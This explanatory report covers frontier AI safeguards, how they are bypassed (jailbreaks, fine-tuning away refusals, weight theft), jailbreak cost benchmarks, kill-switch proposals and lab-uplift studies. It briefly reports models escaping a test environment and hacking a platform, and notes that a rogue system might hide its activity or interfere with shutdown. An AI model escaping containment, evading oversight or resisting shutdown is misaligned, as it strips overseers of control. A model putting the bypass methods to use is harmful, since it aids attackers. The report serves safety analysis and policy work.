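# Misuse of frontier AI after its safeguards are bypassed, and the case for and against a hard stop

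## What safeguards, bypasses and hard stops are

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They write software, answer expert questions in science and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities can help someone break into a hospital's network or work towards a biological or chemical weapon, so developers release these models with safeguards. A safeguard is any measure meant to keep a model from helping with serious harm. Safeguards sometimes fail, and a bypass is any way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should have prevented. During 2026, lawmakers, companies and researchers also considered the hard stop, better known as a kill switch. A hard stop halts a model's operation when a set condition holds, whereas an ordinary safeguard would only refuse a request.

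### Models, weights and access

A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in a large network of simple processing units. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains how developers set these numbers through training. The network works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second round of training, called post-training, then shapes how the model behaves with users.

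Running the finished model is called inference. Chips pass a user's request through the network and produce an answer, without changing the weights. Inference needs chips and electricity throughout, so taking away either one stops the model. This doesn't destroy the model, because the weights are a file, and anyone who still has the file can run the same model on other machines.

Most of the strongest models are hosted, meaning that their weights stay on computers belonging to the developer or a cloud provider. Customers reach them over a network, so every request passes through machines the provider controls. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model without going through a provider. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year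 ahead of the leading open-weight ones. They also stress that publication is irreversible. A platform such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can take a file down, which is a real barrier to casual users, but copies on private machines remain.

Both hosted and open models can also work as agents. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps, for instance by running code or logging in to other services. Some of an agent's actions therefore happen on computers that its developer doesn't own.

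### The layers of safeguards

Developers usually layer several safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of leading AI companies, describes the common layers and acknowledges their weaknesses.

Refusal training is the innermost layer. In post-training, developers show the model dangerous requests paired with refusals, and they reward it for answers preferred by human raters or by another AI system applying written principles. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current methods change surface behaviour but leave the underlying capability in place, so someone who bypasses the refusals can still use it. Developers can also filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the capability never forms. But much of biology and computer security serves both defenders and attackers, and a model without any of it would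 be far less useful to doctors and security engineers.

Classifiers are smaller AI systems that monitor a model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and block whatever they score as dangerous. Some check the user's request. Others check the answer while the model is still producing it, and can cut it off partway. A linear probe is a classifier that needs little computation and checks the model's intermediate calculations for suspicious patterns, so it can sometimes detect a problem when the visible text looks harmless. The developer has to choose a threshold, the score at which a classifier blocks. Lowering it stops more attacks but also causes more false positives, such as blocking a toxicologist's legitimate question. The choice of threshold matters more if the score can halt the whole model.

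Access checks determine who can use a model and which version they get. A developer may verify customers' identities, or release a new model to a small group before opening it to everyone. It may also give selected users a version with looser safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of verified medical researchers who need to discuss pathogens' characteristics for vaccine work. Looser safeguards reduce false positives for these users, but they also make the accounts a target, since an attacker who takes one over meets fewer obstacles.

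Monitoring after the fact catches some of what the other layers miss. Developers keep logs and use software to search them for patterns that no single message reveals, such as one project spread over dozens of innocent-looking questions. Human reviewers then examine what the software flags. They are slow, and their work reduces users' privacy somewhat, but they handle ambiguous cases better than the software does. Depending on the severity, the developer may block a reply, end the session or, in grave cases, go to the police. A series of measures matched to severity is called a graded response, and its last step could be shutting down a whole model.

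Refusal training and data filtering are the only safeguards built into a model's weights. The others run on the provider's servers, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can decide whether to add a classifier.

### Routes to a bypass

A jailbreak works through the input alone, without changing the model. Bengio and colleagues list as examples requests written in Morse code, requests in languages that were rare in the training data, and harmful tasks split into harmless-looking pieces. Many current models resist most known jailbreaks, but new jailbreaks keep appearing, and attackers still succeed fairly often. A universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of harmful requests in a field, is the most valuable kind for an attacker. Someone planning an attack is likely to need many answers, and with a universal jailbreak they don't need to find a new method for each question.

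Fine-tuning, a short additional round of training, can remove a model's refusals by altering its weights. The Frontier Model Forum reports that a few dozen harmful question-and-answer pairs can be enough to undo refusal training. Nobody is in a position to notice when someone does this to an open-weight model. Some developers also sell fine-tuning of their hosted models, where they can at least screen the customer and the data.

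Theft and insider access can give an attacker the strongest models without the safeguards that run on the developer's servers. A thief who copies the weights can fine-tune away any remaining refusals, and an employee with internal access may not need to fine-tune the model at all. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. Developers address information security alongside deployment safeguards in their safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' published policies by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

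A hard stop depends a good deal on how the safeguards were bypassed. A developer can close the account of someone who jailbreaks a model on its own service, but it has no comparable control over a copy of the weights on someone else's machine.

### The parts of a hard stop

People who argue about AI kill switches often have different things in mind. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers have left unclear who would use one, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, an article for *Scientific American* in September 2026, likewise found experts still considering what an emergency stop would involve. A workable definition comes from researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. For Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, in *AI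 Kill Switches*, it is a system that lets an organisation rapidly shut down processes it believes are contributing to an ongoing harmful event. To judge any particular proposal, one needs to know five things about it:

- the trigger, which is the condition that sets off the stop, such as a classifier's score or a confirmed attack;
- who or what decides that the condition holds, whether software, an engineer on duty, a regulator or a court;
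- what the stop halts: a reply, an account, a model or a data centre;
- how the halt happens in practice, for example by revoking passwords, ending inference or cutting power;
- how operation resumes, on whose authority and on what evidence.

Existing designs differ on nearly all of these. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product named Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). It works by blocking the credentials that the agent needs to get into other systems. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed building the control into hardware, using chips that run only with valid authorisation. Most stops take effect only when someone decides to intervene, whereas these chips would not run without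 someone's permission.

Carrying out the halt is harder than it sounds. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could both lawfully and quickly cut the electricity, which is probably the stop most people picture first. Cutting it also wouldn't work reliably, since on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. They criticise the drafters of current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the halt.

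Restarting a model gets even less attention. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives, lets a company appeal against a shutdown order but sets out no other procedure for bringing the model back. Its title and text contain the two phrases that most proposals use, "kill switch" and "shutdown capability". Many of the designs are closer to a suspension than to the final stop that "kill switch" suggests.

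### Emergency stops in industry

Industry has long used machinery of this kind. Feldgoise and colleagues point to refineries and chemical plants, where safety instrumented systems halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. A simpler device is the red button on a factory machine, which a worker who sees danger can press to stop the moving parts. Releasing the button does not restart the machine. Someone has to do that separately, which leaves time to find out what went wrong.

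Instruments or an operator can trigger a hard stop in a nuclear reactor. Control rods enter the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Radioactive decay still produces heat, at first several per cent of full power, so the plant has to keep cooling the core long afterwards. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck, but three of them melted down because the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling.

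Shutting down an AI model does not remove what the model has already produced. Instructions that an attacker has saved stay on the attacker's computer, and malicious software inside a network may keep running without the model that wrote it.

The comparison with a reactor is weaker when it comes to what should trigger a stop. Plant engineers can measure temperature and pressure, and they know roughly which values are dangerous. The danger in misuse depends largely on a person's purpose, and the same question about a virus may come from a vaccine laboratory or from someone planning to release it. Unlike a reactor, a model's weights can also be copied and moved like any other file. Shutting a model down isn't always safe either, because a sudden halt could do damage if, for example, a power company has come to depend on the model for its operations.

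### Misuse and loss of control

In misuse, a person who intends harm uses the model as a tool, whereas in loss of control, an AI system pursues aims that neither its developer nor its user intended. Bengio and colleagues use the second term much more narrowly, only for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

The shutdown proposals of 2026 were mainly a response to loss of control. In July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) links the calls for a government kill switch to that incident. The same week, Congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu wanted clear federal authority "to shut down rogue AI models", according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), an article on his office's website.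 Colgan and colleagues also start from a system that has escaped its deployer's control.

A stop designed for a system that is out of control may fit misuse badly. Such a system might hide what it is doing or interfere with its own shutdown, so the stop has to be something it can't tamper with, and suspending a user achieves little if no user is behind the behaviour. A jailbroken model, by contrast, usually does what someone has asked, and that person can open another account, switch to a rival model or use the answers they already have. Closing one account may be enough to end that person's access to the service. Halting the model for everybody seems to add much only when the bypass has spread, for instance when many people share a universal jailbreak that the developer can't quickly fix.

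Misuse and loss of control overlap. Bengio and colleagues note that a person could deliberately instruct an AI system to undermine human control, and an agent a criminal launched could go further than the criminal wanted. A single proposal can also cover both problems. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the grounds for a government shutdown order mostly concern loss of control, but the power to suspend accounts extends to illegal use. Judging whether a proposal suits misuse therefore requires checking each part, starting with its trigger.

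## How often safeguards fail and what a bypass costs

Developers usually compare a model's safeguards with those of its own predecessor, which makes it hard to compare safeguards across companies. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ran the same attacks against flagship hosted models from four companies: SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of the four were easy and cheap to bypass, while the other two withstood every attack in the test.

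### The FAR.AI leaderboard

The team collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program chose the components at random for 1,000 of these, and one experienced tester put together the other 500. The requests in the attacks came from five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

To save money, Timm and colleagues first tried each attack on eight requests per field. If an attack got harmful help on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it passed that round, on the full set of 72. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one field.

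| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; over $14,000 if one exists |

Random search produced a universal jailbreak about once in 16 tries for Grok 4.5 and once in 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When an expert chose the components, 77% of the attacks on Grok 4.5 and 46% of those on Gemini 3.1 Pro were universal. Expertise mostly improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already found, since the two methods did well in the same fields.

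The averages of $58 and $278 per jailbreak found imply total bills of roughly $3,700 and $5,000. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak but wants to be sure it is reliable. Timm and colleagues estimate the cost of this by multiplying the price of a query by the number of candidates the attacker would try and the number of tests each would need, with a correction for jailbreaks that are near-copies of each other. By this estimate, one universal jailbreak costs $102–$206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the field, and $307–$581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skips the cheap first screening would pay several times as much.

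All these figures cover only query fees, not the attacker's time, the work of building a toolkit like FAR.AI's, or the accounts a provider might close. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the prices because it stayed the same when the team varied its assumptions.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an even lower price of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber field, where the estimate for a single reliable find is $206. It also says the $58 attack works in every field, but in the full results, random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models.

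The biology result is probably real, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Providers blocked most plain biology requests before the model began to answer, so they had evidently put extra work into that field. But a comparison with human judgements showed that the automated graders missed a third of the true successes in biology. If they missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, one that worked on all the biology requests would score about 67%, below the 75% bar. The graders can't have missed that many for every jailbreak, because they passed ten biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Across all fields, they missed about 24% of true successes and wrongly counted only about 2% of failures as successes, so the totals in the table are more likely too low than too high.

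A newer model isn't necessarily better protected. The ten biology jailbreaks no longer worked on Grok 4.5, but random search found more universal jailbreaks for it overall than for Grok 4.3.

FAR.AI used the same attacks to define its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must deploy safeguards that prevent any known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks from reliably getting dangerous help. Other developers have publicly described the necessary defences and already use them, so a model that fails is open to attacks that better engineering could have stopped. Passing is much weaker evidence about a model's security, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

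### What zero finds can prove

Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attacks is still consistent with a true success rate as high as about 0.3%. If each random attack had a chance *p* of being universal, the chance of finding none in 1,000 would be (1 − *p*)^1000, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. FAR.AI's components can form more than 100 million combinations, so if the random sample represented them fairly, this pool could contain up to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks even though the test found none.

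The calculation also doesn't cover attacks outside the pool. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which can be especially effective against well-defended models but cost too much to run on this scale. They tested chat but not agents, and they didn't check whether the answers were accurate or how useful the answers would be to an attacker.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6 Sol. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, developed one in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test.

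OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the institute then found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. The testers had help that ordinary attackers don't get, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and live feedback from the classifiers. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported, and FAR.AI tested the model in the week after its launch, so the two results don't strictly conflict. But the institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. OpenAI thinks that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and aims to make them slow and laborious to find.

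The time a skilled team needs is therefore a more useful measure than whether it succeeds. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK institute's work, that its testers had broken every system they tried, but that the time needed for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. Biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, which is consistent with the extra protection FAR.AI saw in biology.

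### Models released since July

By December 2026, all four companies' July flagships had newer rivals or successors. The broadest recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public test results from the AI security company Gray Swan. It reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets harmful help. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, that chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% and 6.2%.

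These rates count single breaks, which are much easier than universal jailbreaks, so they can't be compared with FAR.AI's. They are still high enough that a persistent attacker could succeed. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 2.9% chance per attempt would have a better-than-even chance of at least one success after 24 attempts. At 6.2%, it would take 11. Real attempts aren't independent, and someone who repeats a failed approach may never get through.

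Gray Swan also ran a public contest in November in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, but only 1,179 participants, roughly one in four, had any success. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

The best-defended models seem to be improving. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

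One safeguard can hide a failure in another. Before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested it with different combinations of safeguards switched on. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that the model refused every request in one biology test with all safeguards on, but that an early version without the separate biology classifiers rarely refused. The classifiers had masked a gap in the model's own training, which testing only the finished service would have missed. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

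Ordinary refusal rates can be just as misleading. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests and on up to 99.4% after a bypass. A buyer who saw only the first number would think it was one of the safest models available.

Any of these figures may also go out of date even if no new model is released. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes testing models regularly on 542 biology prompts, since the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Most models barely changed between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%.

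### The weakest model within reach

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that everyone's protection depends heavily on the weakest frontier models attackers can reach, because someone whom one model refuses will probably try others. In July, a person seeking help with explosives could expect to find a reliable jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for about $164. They had no need to jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which would have cost more than $14,000.

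This weakest-link effect matters less if the less protected model can't do what the attacker needs. But Davies found little sign that more capable models are better protected. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks, so a developer can evidently build a very capable model without protecting it well. Trying one model after another has its own risks, though, since every failed attempt takes time and gives a provider another chance to notice.

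The effect limits the benefit of halting a single model. A hard stop deprives an attacker only of what that model can do beyond the next best one they can bypass. That may be a lot when one developer is far ahead, and very little when several competitors have comparable models. The same limit applies to refusals and account bans, but these leave legitimate users with a working model.

In biology, none of the four hosted models was cheap to break by random search, so an attacker seeking help with biological misuse would have good reason to consider open-weight models instead.

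### Open-weight models

Without a provider's classifiers, the only obstacle to misuse is the resistance the developer trained into the weights, which has so far been slight. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, were brittle. A single bypass worked on many requests without changes, so even people with little skill could get harmful content at scale. According to Davies, open-weight models were generally about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

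Further training can remove a model's safeguards. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) describes an experiment in which ten harmful examples, at a cost of $0.20, were enough to override many of a model's safety features. The method worked about equally well on Meta's Llama 2, whose weights were public, and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through a paid service. Training on some harmless data also weakened the safeguards by accident. The paper concludes that letting customers fine-tune a hosted model brings its risks closer to those of an open model.

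Tests of open-weight models now often assume that users will remove whatever safeguards they can. In *Toward a safer future* (December 2026), the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compared 56 models. It ran the open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers, to simulate a motivated attacker, and tested hosted models through their developers' own services, with whatever protection those included. The test conditions were deliberately uneven because attackers face the same difference.

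An attacker who removes a model's safeguards gains only the capabilities the model already has. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) reports a worst-case test of the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss. For the test, OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It still performed worse than OpenAI o3, a hosted model that the company rated below its High threshold for biological risk. The lack of lasting safeguards on gpt-oss therefore gave attackers little capability that stronger hosted models didn't already have. But o3 is no longer near the frontier, and open-weight models have improved a good deal since.

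The value of a hosted model's safeguards therefore depends largely on how far open models trail the best hosted ones. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated the gap at less than a year. OpenAI judged in September that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. If the estimate holds for this ability too, people could download a comparable model by about September 2027 and remove its safeguards. The gap may be longer for particular skills than for general performance, so that date is rough. Even so, safeguards on a hosted model seem to give defenders months to repair the flaws that a model like Astra can find.

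### The dispute over reporting jailbreaks

Developers can often fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but the people who find one may have no safe way to tell them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

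OpenAI and Anthropic pay rewards for jailbreaks that involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only to researchers they have accepted and who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to discuss jailbreaks without its consent, even ones it has already fixed. The company also judges how serious a report is, using criteria the researcher can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this tempts companies to play down the reports they receive, because a confirmed universal jailbreak is embarrassing.

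A working jailbreak is dangerous until the developer has dealt with it, so there is good reason to keep it secret. The two authors accept this and would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential. They object to agreements that last indefinitely and don't clearly let a researcher warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Because attackers can easily switch models, warning the second company may matter as much as warning the first.

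Google doesn't consider disclosure programmes the right answer to jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it directs people to the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples. They also found that Google's forms have no place to describe a method. Gleave has a professional stake in outside testing, as FAR.AI's chief executive and a co-author of its leaderboard, but most of the gaps he describes are in published policies.

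Anthropic opened a more open programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 after the US government suspended access to the model in June over a reported cyber jailbreak. The programme is unpaid. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The company also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks.

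Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose extending these terms to other fields and eventually handing the work to an independent clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would grade reports by one public standard, alert every affected company and relevant government body at the same time, and let researchers publish after a limited period for repairs. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that passes reports about AI models to that centre.

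A clearinghouse of this kind would do much less for open-weight models. Delaying publication gives a provider time to repair its service, but no developer can patch copies that people have already downloaded. *Security Stress Test* warns that a published bypass for these copies can keep working indefinitely.

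## What a bypassed model adds to an attack

Bypassing a model's safeguards gives an attacker whatever help the model can provide, which may be a great deal or almost nothing. Researchers measure this help as uplift, the difference between what someone can do with the model and what the same person could do with search engines, textbooks, existing software and other models. For example, if an attacker could have found the same instructions online in an afternoon, the uplift is the time saved.

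How much a bypassed model helps depends on who the attacker is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence in biology, distinguishes between novices, experts in neighbouring fields, who may use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge, and specialists, who mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. A novice can improve a great deal and still be far from a working weapon, whereas a specialist may need only a little help to finish one. But there are many more novices, so even a small chance of success for each could matter.

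### An attack as a chain of steps

Most serious attacks need several things to go right. The attacker may have to choose a method, get the materials, do the work, avoid detection and reach the target. If each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances at each step:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

| Five-step attack | Chance that all five steps succeed |
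|---|---|
| Every step at 50% | 3% |
| One step certain, the other four at 50% | 6% |
| Every step at 70% | 17% |
| Every step at 50%, with three tries at each | 51% |

Information alone often has the effect shown in the second row. If a model makes the planning certain to succeed, the other four steps are as hard as before, and the attack still fails about 94 times in 100. By contrast, modest help that raises the chance of success at every step from 50% to 70% makes the attack more than five times as likely to succeed. An assistant that helps the attacker throughout the project, explaining errors and suggesting what to try next, could have this effect without revealing secret information.

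Real steps are rarely equally hard. An attack with four steps that each succeed 90% of the time and one that succeeds 5% of the time also works about 3% of the time overall. Perfecting the four easy steps would raise this only to 5%, but getting the hard step to 50% would raise it to 33%. A high score on a test of a model's abilities is therefore worrying mainly if the test covers a step that usually stops attackers.

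The last row of the table shows how much repeated attempts matter. Retrying takes little effort in many computer intrusions, while a laboratory attempt can take days and use up supplies. A model that speeds up the work can raise the overall chance of success by allowing more attempts, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest direct test of uplift in a laboratory. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. The participants worked with low-risk materials and had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet. The other half also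 had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, so the trial comes close to measuring what a bypassed model would add.

| Task | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core task) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core task) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core task) | 18% | 12% |
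| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with models and five without completed all three core tasks, which was the trial's main measure. This is very weak evidence that models make no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 40% would succeed with models and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

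Models look more useful when partial progress counts. At 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the group with models got through, and this group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. In an analysis devised after seeing the results, the team pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The benefit seems to be modest, and a threefold benefit to the average novice is unlikely for models of that date.

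Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains the weak overall result with the same arithmetic as the chain model, multiplying the chances of success at each of the three tasks. But multiplying the rates in the table predicts that about 2% would succeed at all three with models and 1% without, well below the actual rates. The tasks can't have been independent. Some participants were probably better at laboratory work and tended to succeed at several tasks. The chain model therefore needs the chance of completing each step among people who have already completed the earlier ones. Averages over all novices can understate the danger from the most capable.

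A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory supports the same conclusion, but only weakly. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a three-day procedure using harmless bacteria. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who didn't. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. The paper says that four participants with the model and three without it had succeeded after second attempts, but its description of the attempts adds up to only two without it.

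Bad advice, as well as a lack of hands-on practice, contributed to novices' low success rates in the larger trial, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). The three and a colleague reviewed participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA task for SecureBio and RAND, a research organisation that often advises governments. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials as choosing correctly, but many of the 56 had requested extra components and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

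That is a success rate of 41% for the hands-on part, about twice what the original count implied. If better advice had allowed all 60 to do equally well, about 25 would have completed the task, and the group's success rate would have risen from 16% to 32%. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

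Researchers would also have to run new trials as developers release new models. METR (2026) proposes running one about every six months. It reports that the first trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people full-time for more than a year, and that developers released four frontier models while it was under way.

### Why written tests show more uplift

Novices gain much more from models when the work takes place entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

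With models, the novices outscored experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. This suggests that lacking the kind of expert knowledge these tests measure is no longer much of an obstacle. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no models, however, so the result doesn't mean that a novice with a model is generally as good as an expert.

The exception among the eight tests was a long virology problem, on which participants with models scored 0.53 on average and those without scored 0.58. Everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that a model would have helped most with finding it. Flaws in how they ran this test make the result less reliable, but it is what one would expect if uplift depends on what the attacker already has.

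Models working alone often beat novices using them, so the novices evidently got less out of the models than they could have. Hong and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in the laboratory. Experts write the questions in most biology tests, using the right technical terms, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Participants in both halves of the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from a written explanation.

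The difference between written and laboratory results surprised specialists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a study that accompanied the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 experts and forecasters with strong records. They expected 27% of participants to complete the core tasks with models and 12% without. According to METR, several people lowered their estimates of current risk after seeing the results.

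Recent models still struggle with the judgement that laboratory work requires. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave agents the records that a real laboratory had at 20 decision points and asked them to commit to the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria. The criteria came from the laboratory's actual decisions, so a different but sensible choice could lose marks. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well and often needed only a one-sentence hint to do better, which shows that they had the relevant knowledge. A trained biologist could often supply such a hint, but a novice probably couldn't.

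AI agents may also make specialised biological software easier for non-experts to use. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that agents could usually pick a suitable program when the function was described plainly, with many models scoring around 80%. They did worse when the question described a realistic project, and their reliability in running the programs was mixed. Giving them more biological detail didn't consistently help.

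### Experts and developers' thresholds

There is less evidence for expert uplift than for novice uplift, but expert uplift may matter more. Experts already have the hand skills and can recognise a bad answer, so they largely avoid two of the problems that held novices back. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 suggested changes that made one routine laboratory procedure 79 times more efficient. The other steps in a project still take as long as before, so the whole project doesn't become 79 times faster. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which researchers used AI a great deal but got less help from it in the laboratory.

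Anthropic tested 33 biologists with doctorates on planning, in a trial reported with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Those with a model averaged 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. None of the plans was fully workable. METR points out that controlled laboratory trials with experts are much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no obvious way to score success at something new. It wants researchers to start piloting such trials now.

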